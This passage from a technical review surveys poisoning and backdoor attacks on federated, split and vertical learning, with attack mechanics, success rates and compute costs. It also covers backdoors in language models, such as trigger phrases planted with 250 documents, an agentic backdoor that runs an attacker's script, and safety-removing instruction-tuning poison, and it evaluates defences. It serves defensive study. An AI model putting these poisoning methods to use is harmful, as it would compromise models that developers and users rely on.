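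In the other attack, *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023), the attacker trains a surrogate top model on a small labelled set, 40 images for CIFAR-10, and uses it to label the training data. The attacker then picks a source class, whose images it will later want misclassified, and a target class. It places the trigger on source images where the surrogate's loss is most sensitive to change. It also alters some target-class images so that their activations resemble those of the triggered source images, and the top model learns to give both the target label.

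(The published objective minimises over the bottom model, whereas the text describes altering images. Only the second would be data poisoning.)

The attacker has to decide when to stop inferring labels and start poisoning. In a run of 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, switching after round 10 gave 35% success because the inferred labels were poor. Switching after round 60 gave 85%, and switching after round 90 gave 37% because little training was left. The best of these runs altered 10% of the target class and lowered overall accuracy from 81% to 77%. When the attacker chose two classes that already looked alike, dogs and cats, altering 5% of the target class gave 84% success with no loss of accuracy.

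Naseri and colleagues estimate that the attack needs about 60% accuracy in label inference, but their own results suggest that lower overall accuracy can be enough. When the attacker had labels for only four of the ten classes, its overall inference accuracy was 34%. The backdoor still worked 84% of the time, because the attacker only has to recognise the source and target classes.

| Attack | What the client changes in training | What it reads to infer labels | Labels it needs |
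|---|---|---|---|
| ExPLoit | Nothing | Whole cut-layer gradients, with its activations | None to sort examples; one per class to name the classes |
| VILLAIN | Activations, or inputs in a variant | Lengths of cut-layer gradients | One from the target class |
| Xuan and colleagues | Inputs | Directions of cut-layer gradients | One from the target class |
| Naseri and colleagues | Inputs | Its own activations | 40 for CIFAR-10 |

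An attacker that reads only its own activations has an advantage if the server perturbs the gradients it returns. The attack in *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) infers labels without any gradients from the server, and gradient noise that disrupted two earlier attacks hardly affected it. However, *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) argues that existing inference attacks may be weaker than researchers believed, which would also weaken targeted backdoors. It questions the assumption that a client's activations reflect the labels, so its criticism hardly affects an attack that can read gradients tied directly to the label predictions.

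### Who supplies the trigger

A backdoor also needs someone to supply the trigger at prediction time, which is easy for a vertical client. The bank can't score an applicant without the retailer's activations, so the retailer takes part in every prediction and can add the trigger whenever it likes.

The retailer may not need to poison the training at all. In *Is the Trigger Essential?*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that reads no gradients, in which the attacker trains honestly and misbehaves only once the model is in use. The attacker knows one example of each class, groups its recorded activations around those examples and finds the centre of the target group. It then sends this centre in place of an applicant's real activations, with a little noise and multiplied by a factor slightly larger than the number of honest clients per attacker.

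With four clients, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10. With 32 clients on CINIC-10, it succeeded 54% of the time. Liu and colleagues call this a triggerless backdoor, but it is an evasion attack because it leaves the model unchanged.

A client that can send any activations it likes may therefore not need to plant a backdoor. Poisoning makes more sense for a client that can change only its data. Such a client could submit a reliable customer's purchases in place of an applicant's, but it can't multiply the resulting activations by 3, and the bank's own data may outweigh them. Planting a backdoor trains the top model to prioritize the trigger.

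A trigger in the inputs could also work after the attacker has lost access. Suppose an employee poisons the retailer's records and then leaves. If the trigger is an unusual combination of purchases, an applicant who knows about it can buy those items, and the honest retailer will pass the trigger on. A pattern added to the activations would no longer work, because the employee would not be there to add it. None of these papers tests such a case, and a pattern that real purchases can produce would be more constrained than a white square.

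### The same attacks in other hands

When other researchers reran VILLAIN and Naseri and colleagues' BadVFL on CIFAR-10, they got wildly different success rates.

| Test | Clients | VILLAIN | BadVFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 2 | 98.7% | 85% |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| *ProtoGuard-SL* | 4 | 92% | 89% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 | 10.0% | 15.5% |

The last row comes from *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which compared nine attacks under the same set-up. With ten classes, a trigger that does nothing would score about 10%, so VILLAIN failed completely in two of the three reruns.

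The number of clients can't explain this, since Bai and colleagues reported 98.6% with four clients. The set-ups differ in other ways. *ProtoGuard-SL*, which proposes a defence and reran the attacks as a baseline, used a trigger strength of 1.0 instead of VILLAIN's default of 0.4 and poisoned 5% of the data instead of 1%. Zhao and colleagues trained with Adam and a different bottom model, whereas the original VILLAIN experiments used ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Zhao and colleagues also found that changing the optimiser or model depth can decide whether an attack works. The high figures show that these backdoors are possible, but they are a poor guide to how well an attack would work on a system the attacker didn't choose.

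Zhao and colleagues also object that most papers imitate two organisations by cutting images in half, so they added five datasets with more natural divisions between the parties. Xuan and colleagues' attack worked 99% of the time on one with two classes and 93% on one with three, but only 7% on one with 18. On the satellite images, attacks with triggers in the activations consistently beat those with triggers in the inputs, probably because the bottom model weakens an input trigger before it reaches the server.

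An attack's success could also depend on when training stopped. The success rate of one attack with input triggers fell from 100% to 0% within two consecutive epochs and was back at 100% two epochs later. Accurate labels did not guarantee success either, since LFBA, a 2025 attack that infers labels from gradients, failed on the satellite images even when given the true labels.

Zhao and colleagues' strongest objection is that a client may not know what the model predicts, let alone have a labelled example. They conclude that no existing attack is feasible under that condition. The condition seems too strict for many collaborations. A retailer that helps train a bank's lending model can probably guess the model's purpose, and Liu and colleagues say that partners commonly share a few training examples beforehand.

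Even a client that knows nothing about the task may be able to poison the model. Zhao and colleagues outline an attack in which the client groups the training examples without labels, plants a different trigger for each group, and works out what each trigger does by watching the model's responses once it is in use. They haven't built this attack, and it would work only if the triggers could coexist in one model. When they extended existing attacks to several targets at once, one attack worked every time for the most common class and failed for all the others.

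## Cost, scale and comparison with classic data poisoning

A federated or split-learning client can adjust its poisoning during training. Most earlier research on data poisoning considered an attacker who plants altered data before training starts and sees the result only afterwards, if at all.

### An optimisation inside an optimisation

A classic attacker has to judge each change to the data by the model it will eventually produce. Suppose the attacker wants the input x_t to receive the false label y_adv, and may add a small change δ_i to some of the training inputs x_i. The problem is to

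choose δ to minimise L(w(δ); x_t, y_adv), where w(δ) minimises Σ L(w; x_i + δ_i, y_i).

Researchers call the attacker's task a bilevel problem because it has two parts, a search over possible poisons and ordinary training on the poisoned data. Solving it directly would require retraining the model for every poison the attacker wants to try. Goldblum and colleagues note that early attacks on simple models such as support vector machines could solve the training part exactly, which is impossible for a neural network.

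Back-gradient descent, which Muñoz-González and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces full training with several gradient steps and differentiates through them. For example, a model that predicts w·x might start at w = 3 and train with a learning rate of 0.05 on a poisoned example with input x and label 0. One training step using squared error gives w′ = 3 − 0.3x². If the attacker wants the model to predict 0 for the input 1, the attacker's loss is (w′)². At x = 1, w′ is 2.7, and by the chain rule this loss changes with x at a rate of 2 × 2.7 × (−0.6) = −3.24. Raising x to 1.1 lowers the loss from 7.29 to about 6.95.

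When training takes many steps, the attacker has to carry the derivative back through all of them. According to Goldblum and colleagues, this takes so much memory that the method produced one poisoned example at a time, and its inventors applied it only to a single-layer network. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a running time of about ten days to compute poison for part of MNIST, and the poison had little effect on federated learning.

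MetaPoison (2020) made the approach work on modern networks by differentiating through only two steps of training, but for 24 models at different stages. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated that this took as much computation as about 8,900 epochs of normal training, and they proposed a method that needs much less.

### Gradient matching

The simplest way to make a model misclassify a picture is to add that picture to the training data with the false label. Geiping and colleagues' attacker can't do this, because someone might look at the data. It instead alters other pictures, which keep their correct labels, so that training on them has a similar effect. To have a certain otter classified as a Labrador, the attacker alters pictures of Labradors to minimise

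1 − cos(g_target, g_poison),

where g_target is the gradient of the otter picture with the label "Labrador" and g_poison is the sum of the altered pictures' gradients. The attacker computes both on a surrogate model that has already finished training on clean data. It runs 250 optimisation steps from each of eight random starting points and keeps the best result.

The victim's model starts from different random parameters than the surrogate, so the poison might not work on it. A small training step against g_poison lowers the attacker's loss whenever g_poison is less than 90 degrees from the gradient of that loss. Geiping and colleagues proved that the attack makes progress if this holds throughout training, but the attacker can enforce it only at the surrogate's parameters. In their test, the angle stayed below 90 degrees throughout the victim's training on the poisoned data, whereas on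 clean data it rose above 90 degrees after the first phase.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 90% of the time when 1% of the training images were altered by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel value. On ImageNet, which has over a million images, it succeeded 80% of the time when 0.05% were altered by at most 8 levels. The ImageNet attacks were the first targeted attacks to succeed on ImageNet models trained from scratch.

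However, the surrogate had to resemble the victim. In a CIFAR-10 benchmark with a limit of 8 levels, the attack succeeded 45% of the time when both used the same architecture, but only 8% when the victim used VGG11 instead. Adding VGG11 networks to the surrogates raised success against VGG11 to 35%. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, whose architecture the attacker didn't know, the attack put the false label first in one run out of five.

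Each successful attack makes the model misclassify one image, a much narrower goal than ruining the model. Goldblum and colleagues describe later work that used gradient matching for an availability attack, but that attack altered every image in the dataset.

### The two families compared

| | Classic poisoning | Poisoning by a federated client |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker makes the poison | Once, before training | Once, or again in each round it joins |
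| Knowledge of the current model | None, so it often uses a surrogate | A full copy at the start of the round |
| Feedback during training | None | The next global model it receives |
| Can people inspect the data? | Often, which favours small changes and correct labels | Only at the client |
| Dilution | By clean examples in the dataset | By honest clients' updates, and by rounds the client misses |
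| Goals reached | One misclassified input, a backdoor, or general damage with most of the data poisoned | Confusion between classes or a backdoor, and general damage under favourable conditions |

A federated client is better placed than a classic data poisoner in every respect except dilution. Classic poisoned data affects the shared model at every training step that includes it, whereas a federated client's poisoned data first affects a local copy, which the server then averages with the other clients' copies. This averaging probably helped to defeat Bhagoji and colleagues' attack, which used 1,000 mislabelled copies of one picture.

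A split-learning client gets feedback on every batch through the cut-layer gradient, but it still needs a surrogate for the top model. In the vertical setting, the server also combines all the clients' activations for each example, so a client with half the features has more influence than it would as one of thousands of clients.

### Counting the computation

The optimisation cost of poisoned inputs is roughly

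cost = T × K × c,

where T is the number of attacked rounds, K the number of optimisation steps per round, and c the cost of one gradient with respect to the inputs. A client that attacks in 100 rounds, with 250 steps in each, computes 100 × 250 = 25,000 such gradients. Geiping and colleagues' attacker makes its poison once, with 8 × 250 = 2,000. For the same images and network, the federated client therefore does 12.5 times as much work.

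This estimate of c counts one forward pass of an image through the network as one unit of compute. A backward pass takes about two more, so ordinary training takes about three units per image. Gradient matching also differentiates the training gradient with respect to the pixels, which may bring the total to around six units per step. At 250 steps, each poisoned image then needs 1,500 units per round, 500 times as much as one honest training pass. A phone that normally trains for ten seconds would need about 83 minutes and would probably miss the server's deadline.

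Label scoring, the greedy rule for choosing which labels to flip, needs about one forward pass per image and a small multiplication for each class. This adds only about a third to the compute for a single training pass, whereas the other attack needs the equivalent of 1,500 forward passes per image. Both attacks may also have to estimate the honest gradient from auxiliary data, which takes the same compute for either.

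An attacker can reduce K by starting from the previous round's poison, or move the computation to a faster machine. The amount of computation rises steeply if the attacker makes new poison for every training step, as in per-iteration gradient inversion. Fifty epochs over 50,000 images in batches of 100 contain 25,000 training steps, and 250 optimisation steps for each would require 6.25 million gradients.

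Geiping and colleagues timed their attack on ImageNet at under four GPU-hours and estimated that MetaPoison would take over 500 GPU-days. Their time excludes training the surrogate model, because they downloaded a public one. A federated client is also given a model, but that model changes every round.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research on federated poisoning assumes far too many malicious clients. The attacks they reviewed all aimed to reduce overall accuracy, and typically involved systems of 50 to 100 clients with 20% to 50% of them malicious. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would mean controlling 250 million phones.

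In such cross-device systems, which train on consumer devices, they consider it realistic for an attacker to poison the data of at most 0.1% of clients. They put the limit for forged updates at 0.01%, because the attacker has to break into each device. The attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, but would also have to evade Android's security checks and keep its code working as the app changes. They point out that someone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

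The server also samples only some of the clients in each round. With 1,000 sampled clients and a compromise rate of 0.1%, the expected number of malicious clients per round is

1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

If 0.1% of clients are malicious and each round samples 1,000 clients at random, about 37% of rounds include no malicious client (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), another 37% include exactly one, and 26% include two or more. A single malicious client's update makes up a thousandth of the average. If the honest updates agreed with one another, the malicious update would have to be more than 999 times as long as each of theirs to reverse the average's direction, which is far harder with poisoned data than with a forged update.

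When the server samples more clients per round, the malicious share varies less from round to round, but its expected value stays the same. With 5,000 sampled clients, an average of five are malicious, and fewer than 1% of rounds have none. In tests with 1% of clients malicious, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the number of sampled clients had no noticeable effect on data poisoning.

The evidence for the 0.1% rate comes from smaller systems. On CIFAR-10, the server sampled 25 of 1,000 clients in each of 1,000 rounds, and on FEMNIST it sampled 50 of 34,000 in each of 500 rounds. In both cases, malicious clients would have taken part only about 25 times in total, so the small accuracy losses under plain averaging are unsurprising. The paper gives the FEMNIST loss as two percentage points in its introduction but about five in its results. With robust aggregators, the loss was at most about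 one point.

### Replies to the critique

The argument is much weaker for cross-silo systems, in which a few institutions train together and usually all take part in every round. One dishonest hospital among ten is 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that forged updates are unlikely because such institutions sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. They also tested data poisoning by the institutions' users, such as bank customers who submit false data. It had no effect, whether they spread the malicious users evenly over 50 institutions or concentrated them in a few. But malicious users were a small share of the total, so even concentrating them poisoned very few institutions. The result is therefore weak evidence about a system of ten hospitals in which one is dishonest.

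The critique also covers only attacks on overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in federated learning even when the server uses advanced defences.

An attacker does not always need to control any clients. It can publish poisoned data for honest clients to download, which avoids the cost of breaking into phones. Harmful data can also enter training without an attacker. *FedDetox* (2026) describes "unintended data poisoning", in which clients unknowingly fine-tune a language model on toxic text from web crawls or chat logs and so weaken its safety training.

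Even the 0.1% limit allows a million poisoned phones in Gboard's case. The 0.01% limit for forged updates allows 100,000 phones, which would cost about $2.5 million at $25 each, plus the expense of running them. Few criminals would pay this to make a keyboard slightly worse, but a government might pay it for a backdoor. Chen and colleagues consider control of 1% to 10% of clients realistic.

### How many poisoned documents does a language model need?

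Research on centralised language models since 2025 challenges the practice of measuring poison as a percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish.

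Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of documents predicted success far better than their share. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

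A plausible explanation is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the association. However, a similar backdoor did slowly weaken when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone.

More complicated behaviour seems to need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models further on clean data, as a developer would. When 0.1% of the pretraining data (about 500,000 documents) was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary file path, their largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The figure fell to 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string, and to 1.4% in a single run with the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents.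 Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, but their models didn't have to keep the backdoor through later training.

General damage follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was approximately

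C·ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share of the data and the constants C and a vary with model size and training time. If a were 1, a tenth of the poison share would do a tenth of the damage, and if a were 2, it would do a hundredth. This supports Shejwalkar and colleagues on availability attacks, because adding honest data reduces the harm, while the results on document counts make their argument hard to extend to backdoors.

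### Poisoned federated instruction tuning

How clients train partly determines whether the count rule carries over to federated learning. If each client takes one gradient step on all its data and the server weights the results by the number of examples, the average is the same gradient that a centralised system would compute on the combined data, so it doesn't matter which sampled client holds the poison. If clients take several local steps, the poison's location matters because each client's model changes before the server averages.

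The most direct evidence comes from instruction tuning, which trains a language model on example requests and answers. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Llama 2, on question-answering data. Training involved ten clients and 100 rounds, and clients updated only a small set of added parameters. All the clients were honest, but some of their data contained a trigger, either an ordinary word such as "Firstly" or a rare string such as "cf". The attacker therefore needed no access to the model or to any client.

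*FedGraph* (2026), a paper on a defence, also counts how many compromised clients a backdoor needs in federated fine-tuning. Its false-positive rates suggest it used ten clients as well. The table gives results under plain averaging.

| Experiment | Clients with poison | Poison in their data | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | All 10 | 2% | Over 70% |
| Zhao and colleagues | All 10 | 10% | 93% to 99.5% |
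| Zhao and colleagues | 1 of 10 | 10% | Under 1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 4 of 10 | 10% | Over 60% |
| *FedGraph* | 1 | Not comparable | 13% |
| *FedGraph* | 2 | Not comparable | 15% |
| *FedGraph* | 3 | Not comparable | 73% |

Poisoning one client had little effect in either experiment, so averaging protects against an isolated attacker. The protection disappears when the poison is spread across clients. Zhao and colleagues don't define the 10% precisely, but if it refers to each affected client's data, as one of their headings suggests, the poison on four clients made up 4% of all the data. Half as much poison spread over all ten clients worked about as well. An attacker who publishes a popular dataset may therefore do better than one who takes over a single participant.

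Other attacks try to change how the model treats certain requests without using a secret trigger. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested malicious clients that teach a model to refuse questions on a chosen topic. Each client had 500 examples, 3% of them safety training data. As the malicious share rose from 1% to 20%, the model refused more often. At 20%, its general helpfulness and safety also tended to fall, which would make the attack easier to notice.

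The opposite attack removes refusals. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) had malicious clients train on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The poison took almost no effort to make, since public safety datasets contain examples marked as unsafe and an ordinary language model can generate more. The attack lowered the model's safety rate by as much as 70%. Ye and colleagues argue that honest and malicious clients both teach the model to answer in detail instead of refusing, so their updates look alike. If so, honest clients may do little to cancel the attack unless their own data includes refusals.

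Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the false label 7, along with ordinary images of some other digits. When they added the patch to test images of those other digits, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Because the clean images paired the same digits with their correct labels, the model learned to associate the false label with the patch rather than the digit.

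Honest clients in a federated system supply this kind of contrast, because they have similar examples without the trigger. But Clarke and colleagues mixed all the data in one training run, and separate local training followed by averaging might weaken the effect. In their language model experiments, the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data they added. A malicious client can supply the contrast itself by including some clean examples with its poisoned ones, which requires no knowledge of anyone else's data or gradients.

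## Defences in federated learning

Most defences against malicious clients look for updates that differ from the rest. They easily catch a client that sends random numbers or multiplies its update by ten. A client that poisons its data is harder to identify, because it runs the normal training code on its examples. Its update may have an ordinary length, as with the optimised label flips, and its direction may also look ordinary. A client that relabels its dog images as cats still trains correctly on its horses and ships, so much of its update agrees with the other clients' updates.

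A server that removes unusual updates can also discard updates from honest clients, such as a hospital that treats a rare disease. Suppose ten honest clients each hold images of a different digit, and one pixel is bright only in images of 3s. At the start, the model gives every digit a probability of 0.1. For the weight that connects this pixel to the score for 3, the client with the 3s computes a gradient of 1 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.9. The other nine compute 0, because the pixel is dark in their images. The mean is −0.09, so training with the mean raises the weight. The median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end, so neither changes the weight, even though no client is attacking.

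*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind 17 defences. Ten of the defences, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. FoolsGold instead assumes that honest clients' data differ, and treats updates as suspicious if they are too similar.

### When the plain mean has the better guarantee

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that the plain mean can outperform the rules designed to replace it. In its setting, a fraction δ of the clients have false labels but otherwise follow the protocol. At each step, every client computes a gradient on one random example, uses it to update a running average (its momentum) and sends that average to the server.

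The proof depends on two distances, both measured from the average gradient of the honest clients at the current model:

- **Heterogeneity, ξ:** no honest client's gradient is further away than ξ.
- **Disturbance, A:** no poisoned client's gradient is further away than A.

A forger can make A arbitrarily large, but a client that flips labels cannot. In softmax regression, the size of the inputs limits the gradient whatever the label. Peng and colleagues showed that for non-negative inputs, such as pixel values, ξ and A are both at most 2√K·a, where K is the number of classes and a is the largest norm of any client's average input.

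The error is the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient, averaged over training. After long training, it is of order δ²A² for the mean and ρ²ξ² for a robust aggregator. The constant ρ limits how far the aggregator's output can be from the honest average, as a multiple of the distance between that average and the farthest honest update.

The mean therefore has the better guarantee when δA is smaller than ρξ, which requires a large ξ. If clients have nearly identical data, ξ is close to zero and a robust aggregator stays close to the honest average, while poisoned gradients can still pull the mean away by up to δA. The robust aggregator can err much more when clients' data differ greatly.

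In the extreme case, each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has. Peng and colleagues proved that ξ is then at least (1 − 1/R)(1 − 1/K)·a, where R is the number of honest clients. With nine honest clients and ten classes, ξ is at least 0.8a, while A is at most about 6.3a if the poisoned client's inputs are similar in size. The two are of the same order, although these bounds allow A to be up to about eight times as large as ξ. In the experiments with one class per client, the measured values of A and ξ were close.

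The table compares the guarantees when A and ξ are of the same order. Centred clipping limits how far each update can lie from the previous round's result, and FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the mean of those that remain. The last two columns set ξ to 1 and ignore constant factors.

| Rule | Order of the error | 10% of clients poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | δ²ξ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
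| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.02 | 9 |
| Lower bound for any rule | δ²ξ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The lower bound applies to every algorithm that cannot identify the honest clients. Its proof resembles the earlier argument about ten users, in which the same data fits two different groups of honest users.

The mean matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, so no other rule can offer a much better guarantee in this case. But the entries for the robust aggregators are upper bounds on their error, so they don't prove that the trimmed mean will do worse than the mean on a particular dataset. The mean's guarantee also remains optimal with 90% of clients poisoned, even though the model might well be useless at that point.

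The result is also specific to label poisoning. A client that can choose its inputs may be able to produce a much larger A, especially in a deep network when the server does not limit pixel values. Peng and colleagues analysed one gradient per round, whereas FedAvg clients usually take several local steps.

### Ten clients, one of them poisoned

Peng and colleagues tested the theory with ten clients, one of which had poisoned labels. They trained softmax regression and a small two-layer network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The poisoned client either changed every label b to 9 − b or replaced it with the label to which the current global model assigned the lowest probability.

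In softmax regression with identically distributed data, the mean was clearly less accurate than the robust aggregators, which all stayed close to their accuracy without an attack. When the clients' data differed mildly, FABA and LFighter, a clustering defence, did best. When each client held a single class, every aggregator lost accuracy, and the mean lost the least. Some of that loss was unavoidable because only the poisoned client had examples of its class.

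Results for the neural networks were similar, except that the mean also did well on identically distributed data. When each client held data from only one class, the mean was again the best aggregation rule, and the trimmed mean failed. The mean generally remained the best in this split when two or three of the ten clients were poisoned.

A more detailed test on the two-layer network varied the data split and the share of the poisoned client's labels that were false. The parameter β controls the split, and smaller values give clients more uneven mixtures of classes. The table shows some of the results, as accuracy in percent.

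| β | False labels | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 94.15 | 93.82 | 94.23 | 94.37 | 93.71 |
| 0.1 | None | 94.07 | 92.51 | 94.04 | 91.70 | 91.34 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.27 | 83.05 | 94.26 | 94.49 | 80.54 |
| 0.03 | 80% | 91.59 | 86.79 | 80.19 | 83.13 | 78.69 |
| 0.03 | 100% | 83.12 | 81.52 | 74.37 | 93.96 | 75.14 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.56 | 91.64 | 86.78 | 86.81 | 80.08 |
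| 0.01 | 100% | 85.05 | 82.78 | 77.31 | 81.62 | 72.58 |

At β = 0.01, the trimmed mean was already 14 points behind the mean before the attacker changed any labels. Under the full attack, the mean lost 9.5 points and the trimmed mean lost only 7.5. The mean still did better overall because it kept information from honest clients that the trimmed mean discarded.

The mean also did much worse than other methods in some uneven splits. At β = 0.1 with every label flipped, it was 11 points behind FABA and LFighter. Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when clients' data differ enough, or when the disturbance from false labels is comparable to the differences between honest gradients. This advice is hard to apply, since the server would need to know which clients are honest to measure either quantity.

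### Why optimised flips still damage the mean

The optimised flips of El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi did substantial damage under the plain mean, but their experiments differ from those of Peng and colleagues in several ways.

| | Peng and colleagues | El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker reads | Nothing, or only the global model | The model and all gradients at every step |
| Which labels change | Those of one to three clients in ten | The most harmful ones, up to 45% of the batch |
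| Clients' data | From identically distributed to one class each | Identically distributed |
| Measure of harm | Gradient of the honest loss in the theory, test accuracy in the experiments | Test accuracy |

The theorem allows any choice of false labels, so it also covers optimised flips, which bring the disturbance closer to its maximum. But when the data are identically distributed, ξ is small and the mean has no theoretical advantage, so damage to the mean is to be expected.

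More surprisingly, the flips also damaged the median and the trimmed mean, which should do well when clients have similar data. Sampling noise is a likely reason. Gradients from small batches differ even when the underlying data doesn't, which can make poisoned gradients hard to distinguish from honest ones. Momentum averages much of this noise away. Peng and colleagues note that without momentum, a robust aggregator's error gains a term of order ρ²σ², where σ² is the variance of a single example's gradient. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi used stochastic gradient descent without momentum. Their larger budgets also far exceeded what their trimmed mean could remove.

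The different measures of harm also matter, because a small gradient means that the honest loss has nearly stopped changing, which can happen at a model with poor accuracy. Neither set of experiments tested optimised flips with one class per client, the split in which the mean did best. A malicious client in that split could relabel only one class of images, so it would have fewer harmful flips to choose from than an attacker with access to everyone's labels.

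### Weak tests of defences

Defences often look better in the papers that introduce them than in later tests. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers and found that about 30% used only MNIST, which is easy to defend, and 40% used simplistic attacks. It re-evaluated three representative defences and found that such choices had led to wrong conclusions about robustness. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoor attacks and defences on image and text tasks under common, more practical conditions, and found failures that earlier work had missed. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, training algorithm and data split, and tests each defence against both poisoned data and forged updates.

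A demanding test also needs an adaptive attacker, one that knows which defence the server uses and adjusts to it. At β = 0.03, LFighter reached 94% accuracy when the poisoned client flipped all its labels, but only 83% when it flipped 80% of them. An attacker that knew the server used LFighter could therefore have done more harm by flipping fewer labels.

### Norm clipping

Norm clipping shortens any update u that is longer than a limit M:

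u / max(1, ‖u‖/M).

Norm clipping scales any client update longer than a limit M down to length M. With M = 2, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6), which has the same direction. The server needs to see each client's update and choose M, but it doesn't need clean data or an estimate of how many clients are malicious.

Clipping is effective against a client that scales up its update to outweigh everyone else's. It should also help against poisoned inputs with extreme values, which can produce very long gradients. It hardly affects poison whose gradients are of ordinary length, and lowering the clipping threshold M to catch such poison would shorten honest updates too.

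Attackers have adapted to clipping. Zhang and colleagues describe an edge-case backdoor that trains the model to misclassify rare inputs, such as digits in an unusual handwriting style. In one version, the attacker repeatedly pulls its model back within the permitted distance of the global model during training, so clipping does not change its update. This version requires control of the training code.

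### Clustering output-layer gradients

LFighter (Jebreel et al., 2024) uses only the gradients of the output layer. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) explains the focus on this layer by noting that honest and malicious clients pull the outputs for the source and target classes in opposite directions.

Suppose the model assigns a picture of a dog a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". An honest client's prediction errors for these outputs are −0.4 and +0.3. A client that has relabelled the picture as a cat gets +0.6 and −0.7. The difference between the two clients would be much smaller when averaged over a whole update, because most parameters have little to do with dogs or cats.

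LFighter sorts the clients' gradients into two clusters and discards the smaller, denser one, on the assumption that attackers with the same goal produce similar gradients. This works when honest clients have similar data. If one honest client has only examples of dogs and another only examples of cats, their output-layer gradients point in different directions, and the clustering may separate these two clients instead of isolating the attackers. At β = 0.01 with no attack, accuracy was nearly eight points lower with LFighter than with the mean. The greedy label attack could also be difficult for LFighter because it flips many classes at once and its clients need not form a dense cluster. Peng and colleagues' least-likely-label attack adapts to the global model but not to LFighter.

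*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) also clusters output-layer gradients, but treats the larger, denser cluster as trusted. In the first few rounds, the server records how similar the trusted clients' gradients are to one another. In later rounds, it rejects any client whose similarity score is too far from that baseline.

The tests used 50 clients, moderately uneven data and a single relabelled class. On CIC-Darknet2020, a set of network traffic records, 25% of clients were malicious after five opening rounds. The model still recognised 76.8% of the source class, compared with less than 1% under Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME. The advantage was much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, at 92.3% against 88.8% for the trimmed mean. The paper reports a 412% improvement there, but its results table does not support that figure. Some of the network results also look unstable.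 Under the median, for example, the model recognised 35% of the source class with 5% of clients malicious and 80% with 10%.

GShield needs attack-free opening rounds, which the experiments ensured by adding the malicious clients only afterwards. This guaranteed period of honest training is a requirement comparable to clean auxiliary data, which Sameera and colleagues say the method does not need. An attacker that takes part from the first round could influence the baseline, which the fixed label flips in these tests were not designed to do.

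### Comparing updates with trusted data

In FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset of its own and uses the resulting update g₀ as a reference. Each client's trust score is the cosine between its update and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by trust score. Three clients with cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2 would get weights of about 62%, 38% and zero.

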